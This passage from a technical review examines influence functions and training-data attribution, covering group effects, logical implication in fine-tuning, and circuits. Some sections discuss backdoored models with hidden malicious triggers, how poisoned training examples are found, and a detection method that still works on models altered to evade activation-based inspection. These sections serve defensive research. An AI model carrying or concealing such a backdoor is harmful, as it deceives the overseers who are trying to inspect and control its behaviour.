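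The vector filter does not estimate the effect of training on an example, so its success supports the choice of concept more than influence functions. That choice also changed the ranking considerably. On three of the four misalignment datasets, scores from the two measured quantities correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, even though both used the same treatment of curvature.

Image generators raise the same problem. Park, Lai and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept-TRAK* that attribution for a whole image does not isolate the training examples behind its style or one object in it, and they design separate loss functions for such elements.

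Using a concept direction also assumes that the direction represents the behaviour. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) compared ordinary probes for an image network with sparse ones, which use only a few of the activations. For the concept "snakes", the sparse probes produced closely matching lists of the most influential images, but these lists differed from the ordinary probe's. The ordinary probe's list may be better, since the sparse probes detected the concept less well, but the result shows that two probes for the same concept can give different lists of influential training images.

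Researchers must also know which concept to look for. Kowal and colleagues tried to remove this requirement in a small experiment with a 33-million-parameter model that they had trained to respond maliciously to a hidden trigger. They compared the model's internal features before and after that training and used the new features as concepts, without any information about the trigger. With the resulting scores, they could identify the training examples that contained the trigger, with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946. However, this method requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared.

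### When either of two examples is enough

Suppose a training set contains two identical examples, and either one is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing one changes almost nothing, but removing both eliminates the behaviour. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and scores for single examples do not capture it.

A one-parameter model shows the size of the problem. Each copy of a training example adds a loss of ½(θ − 1)², and a weak penalty of 0.005θ² pulls the parameter θ towards 0. With k copies, the total loss is lowest at θ = k/(k + 0.01), so θ is 0.995 with two copies, 0.990 with one and 0 with none.

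| Copies removed | Influence formula | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.0025 | −0.0049 |
| Both | −0.0050 | −0.9950 |

Retraining without each copy in turn would also suggest that neither matters, so more accurate scores for single examples would not help. Adding up the scores of similar passages doesn't help either, since the total for both copies is only 0.0050.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, correct the estimate for copies of one example in a linear classifier by dividing the copies' summed influence by 1 minus their combined leverage. The same correction is exact for the model above, where each of the two copies has a leverage of 1/2.01. Dividing by 1 − 2/2.01 multiplies the estimate by 201, which turns 0.0050 into 0.9950. The factor is large when few of the remaining examples constrain the parameters in the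 same direction as the removed ones.

Most groups in real data are less extreme. Koh and colleagues trained regularized logistic regressions on five datasets and removed 1,700 different groups from each, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. They tried to make the estimates fail by choosing examples that shared a feature, formed a cluster or all had high influence on the same query. The predicted and actual effects still had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. In a separate test that grouped crowdworkers' examples by the worker who wrote them, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.86.

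These results support using summed scores to compare groups, at least for convex models. They give less support for using the sums to explain a behaviour. To test where a behaviour came from, a researcher would want to remove nearly every example of a given kind, and the rule is most likely to fail for such a group. Koh and colleagues also constructed datasets in which the sum has little correlation with the actual effect, or has the wrong sign. They left open whether their findings extend to neural networks.

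#### When effects add up

Saunshi and colleagues identify what is left out when the influences of individual examples are added up to estimate the effect of deleting a group. They imagine including each example in the training set at random with probability p. *Harmonic analysis* then splits the measured quantity into a constant, a term for each example, a term for each pair, and so on for larger groups. An example's average influence comes from its own term. The average effect of deleting a group is p times the sum of its members' influences, plus a remainder. This remainder comes only from the terms for pairs and larger groups within the deleted group, and adding up scores is exact when it is zero.

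Applied to the two copies, with the behaviour equal to 1 if either is present and 0 otherwise, the theorem gives these values:

| Chance of including each example | Influence of each copy | Predicted effect of deleting both | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

When a training example has a copy in the dataset, removing the example affects the model only if the copy is also missing. Methods that retrain on random halves of the data would therefore give each copy a high score, because the other is often absent. An influence function starts from the full dataset, where both are present, so it gives each a score near zero.

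The gap widens when a behaviour depends on many similar examples. Suppose it appears only if more than half of 11 similar examples are present, and each is present with probability 0.9. Deleting all 11 has about 68 times the effect that their individual influences predict. With 21, the factor rises to about 8,200, which illustrates the exponential growth that Saunshi and colleagues describe.

The choice of what to measure can cause part of the problem. A probability can't rise above 1, so once a model is confident, each further example seems to add nothing. Saunshi and colleagues show that if the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by 1 minus the probability) rise steadily with the number of related examples, the effects on the log-odds add up exactly, even though the effects on the probability don't. Measuring log-odds would not help with the pair of copies, because the second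 copy really does add almost nothing.

Saunshi and colleagues found that linear functions often fit real networks well, but redundancy can still be present, because the constant counts as part of the fit. With two copies and p = 0.9, the behaviour is present in 99% of the trained models, so a constant is already nearly right, and the pair term makes up less than 1% of the function's average square. But the individual influences still miss more than four fifths of the effect of deleting both copies.

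### Shared properties and logical relations

The highest-ranked examples usually share several properties, and only some of them may affect the model. We already saw this problem with the passages for the shutdown reply.

Koh and colleagues studied groups of training examples, each labelled by a different user-written rule for deciding whether a text describes a chemical as causing a disease. Rules that labelled more examples had more influence, but a rule's accuracy made no clear difference. At least part of the reason was that each rule gave only positive or only negative labels. Removing a rule that covered many examples therefore changed the balance between the two labels, which improved the model's results on one class and worsened them on the other. A researcher who read the texts in the most influential groups would have found a common subject or style, but would probably have missed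 the balance of labels.

When a passage ranks highly for a language model's output, the output does not necessarily follow logically from what the passage states. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, tested whether influence follows such logical connections. They measured influence directly instead of using the formula. Starting each time from the same copy of Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, they fine-tuned it on one short text and recorded how its loss changed on all the others. The texts used invented names, so the model could not already know the facts.

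Training a model on "an A is a B" and "all Bs have a C" barely changed the probability it assigned to "an A has a C" or to its denial. After training on a causal chain from A to Z, the model was no more likely to state that A leads to Z than that Z leads to A. Training on "A belongs to B" did not help it reject "B belongs to A". Influence depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning.

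When Matelsky and colleagues instead put the same facts in the prompt, the model got the direction of causes right and did somewhat better on membership, though word order still mattered too much. The model could therefore use at least some of these relations when the facts were in the prompt, but a single round of training on them did not have the same result.

The influence formula can't represent the direction of an implication. Swapping the training example and the query leaves ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z) unchanged, as long as both use the same kind of loss, so "dogs are mammals" has exactly as much influence on "mammals are dogs" as the reverse. Grosse and colleagues could find an effect of word order because they measured only the probability of the name given the rest of the sentence. Matelsky and colleagues found roughly symmetric influence in a small image network but not in Phi-3. Fine-tuning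 a language model therefore produces asymmetries that a first-order score misses, although the asymmetries they measured did not follow the direction of logical implication.

Matelsky and colleagues show that a sentence can imply an output and have almost no influence on it, so a passage's high rank is poor evidence that the model drew an inference from it. Their results don't show that influence in pretraining is unrelated to logical implication. The study covers one fairly small model, and a single text provides a weak training signal. In pretraining, a model may see the same fact in many wordings, alongside text that draws conclusions from it. The researchers also suggest that large fine-tuning sets and helpful prompts make up for the failures they found.

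### Influence and circuits

Even if influence scores correctly identified the training examples a model learned a behaviour from, they would not explain how the model produces it, because each score combines the effects of all the parameters into one number.

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) gives an example of more direct evidence. The researchers trained a transformer on two arithmetic tasks that shared one intermediate result and each had another of their own. When they disabled the parts of the network that computed the shared result, performance collapsed on both tasks, whichever task they had used to find those parts. A list of influential sums could suggest that the two tasks are related, but it would not identify the intermediate result or show that the network depends on it.

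Defenders of influence functions can reply that influence carries information about mechanisms. Two examples influence each other when changes to the same parameters affect both, and examples that use the same circuit should be sensitive to the same parameters. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) rely on this argument in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, where they use influence to judge whether two inputs engage the same internal mechanisms. They cite an experiment on modular arithmetic as a demonstration that influence captures "reliance on distinct computational circuits".

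*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) trained a two-layer transformer to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. It then computed the covariance from the Bayesian influence function for each pair of 10,000 inputs. Pairs from the same task often had large covariances, while those from different tasks had covariances close to zero. A map of the inputs showed one cluster for addition, one for division, and a small separate cluster for trivial divisions, where the number being divided is 0.

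Adam and colleagues had predicted the separation. They show that if two tasks depend on separate sets of parameters, their losses have zero covariance. But zero covariance does not prove that the parameters are separate. Suppose random changes to two parameters, a and b, are independent and have equal variance. If the loss on one task changes with a + b and the loss on the other with a − b, the covariance is Var(a) − Var(b), which is zero, even though both tasks depend on both parameters.

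The experiment's design also made this result more likely. Each task had its own vocabulary, so the parameters that represent the input tokens were separate from the start, whatever the later layers did. Adam and colleagues write that they don't understand the network well enough to establish whether its two mechanisms are separate, and that the covariances show correlation, not causation. Keenan and colleagues therefore claim more for the experiment than Adam and colleagues did. The experiment does show that influence can recover a known division between tasks without labels for which task each input belongs to. Confirming that the division corresponds to two circuits would require disabling parts of the network, as in the circuit-probing study.

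When the same covariances were computed for a network trained on ImageNet, the photographs most strongly correlated with a given one sometimes shared its category and sometimes its texture, colours or cluttered layout. The groups indicate which photographs the network treats alike, but a person still has to work out what each group has in common.

Keenan and colleagues provide further evidence from *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. Because the researchers know which inputs contain a trigger, they know which the model should process abnormally. Their method flags a new input if the model's losses on it correlate weakly with its losses on a small set of trusted inputs. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also worked on language models altered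 to hide the backdoor from methods that inspect activations.

They explain the result by arguing that a backdoor must use directions in which the loss on normal data is nearly flat, since otherwise it would hurt performance on that data. Influence functions give those directions the most weight. If they are right, heavy damping or projection onto high-curvature directions could hide the mechanisms that matter most for safety.

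This is stronger evidence than the arithmetic experiment gave that influence responds to differences in processing, because the trigger changes what the model does with an otherwise normal input. The evidence is still indirect, because the method also flags adversarial images and images unlike the training data, so a weak correlation may reflect an unusual input instead of a separate circuit. A flag also doesn't describe the mechanism. Keenan and colleagues present anomaly detection as a way to choose which cases to examine with other interpretability methods.

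Researchers could also identify a mechanism first and then rank training examples by their effect on its activity. Kowal and colleagues suggest extending their method from concept directions to circuits in this way. The ranking would show which examples strengthen the mechanism, but researchers would have to find the mechanism by other means.
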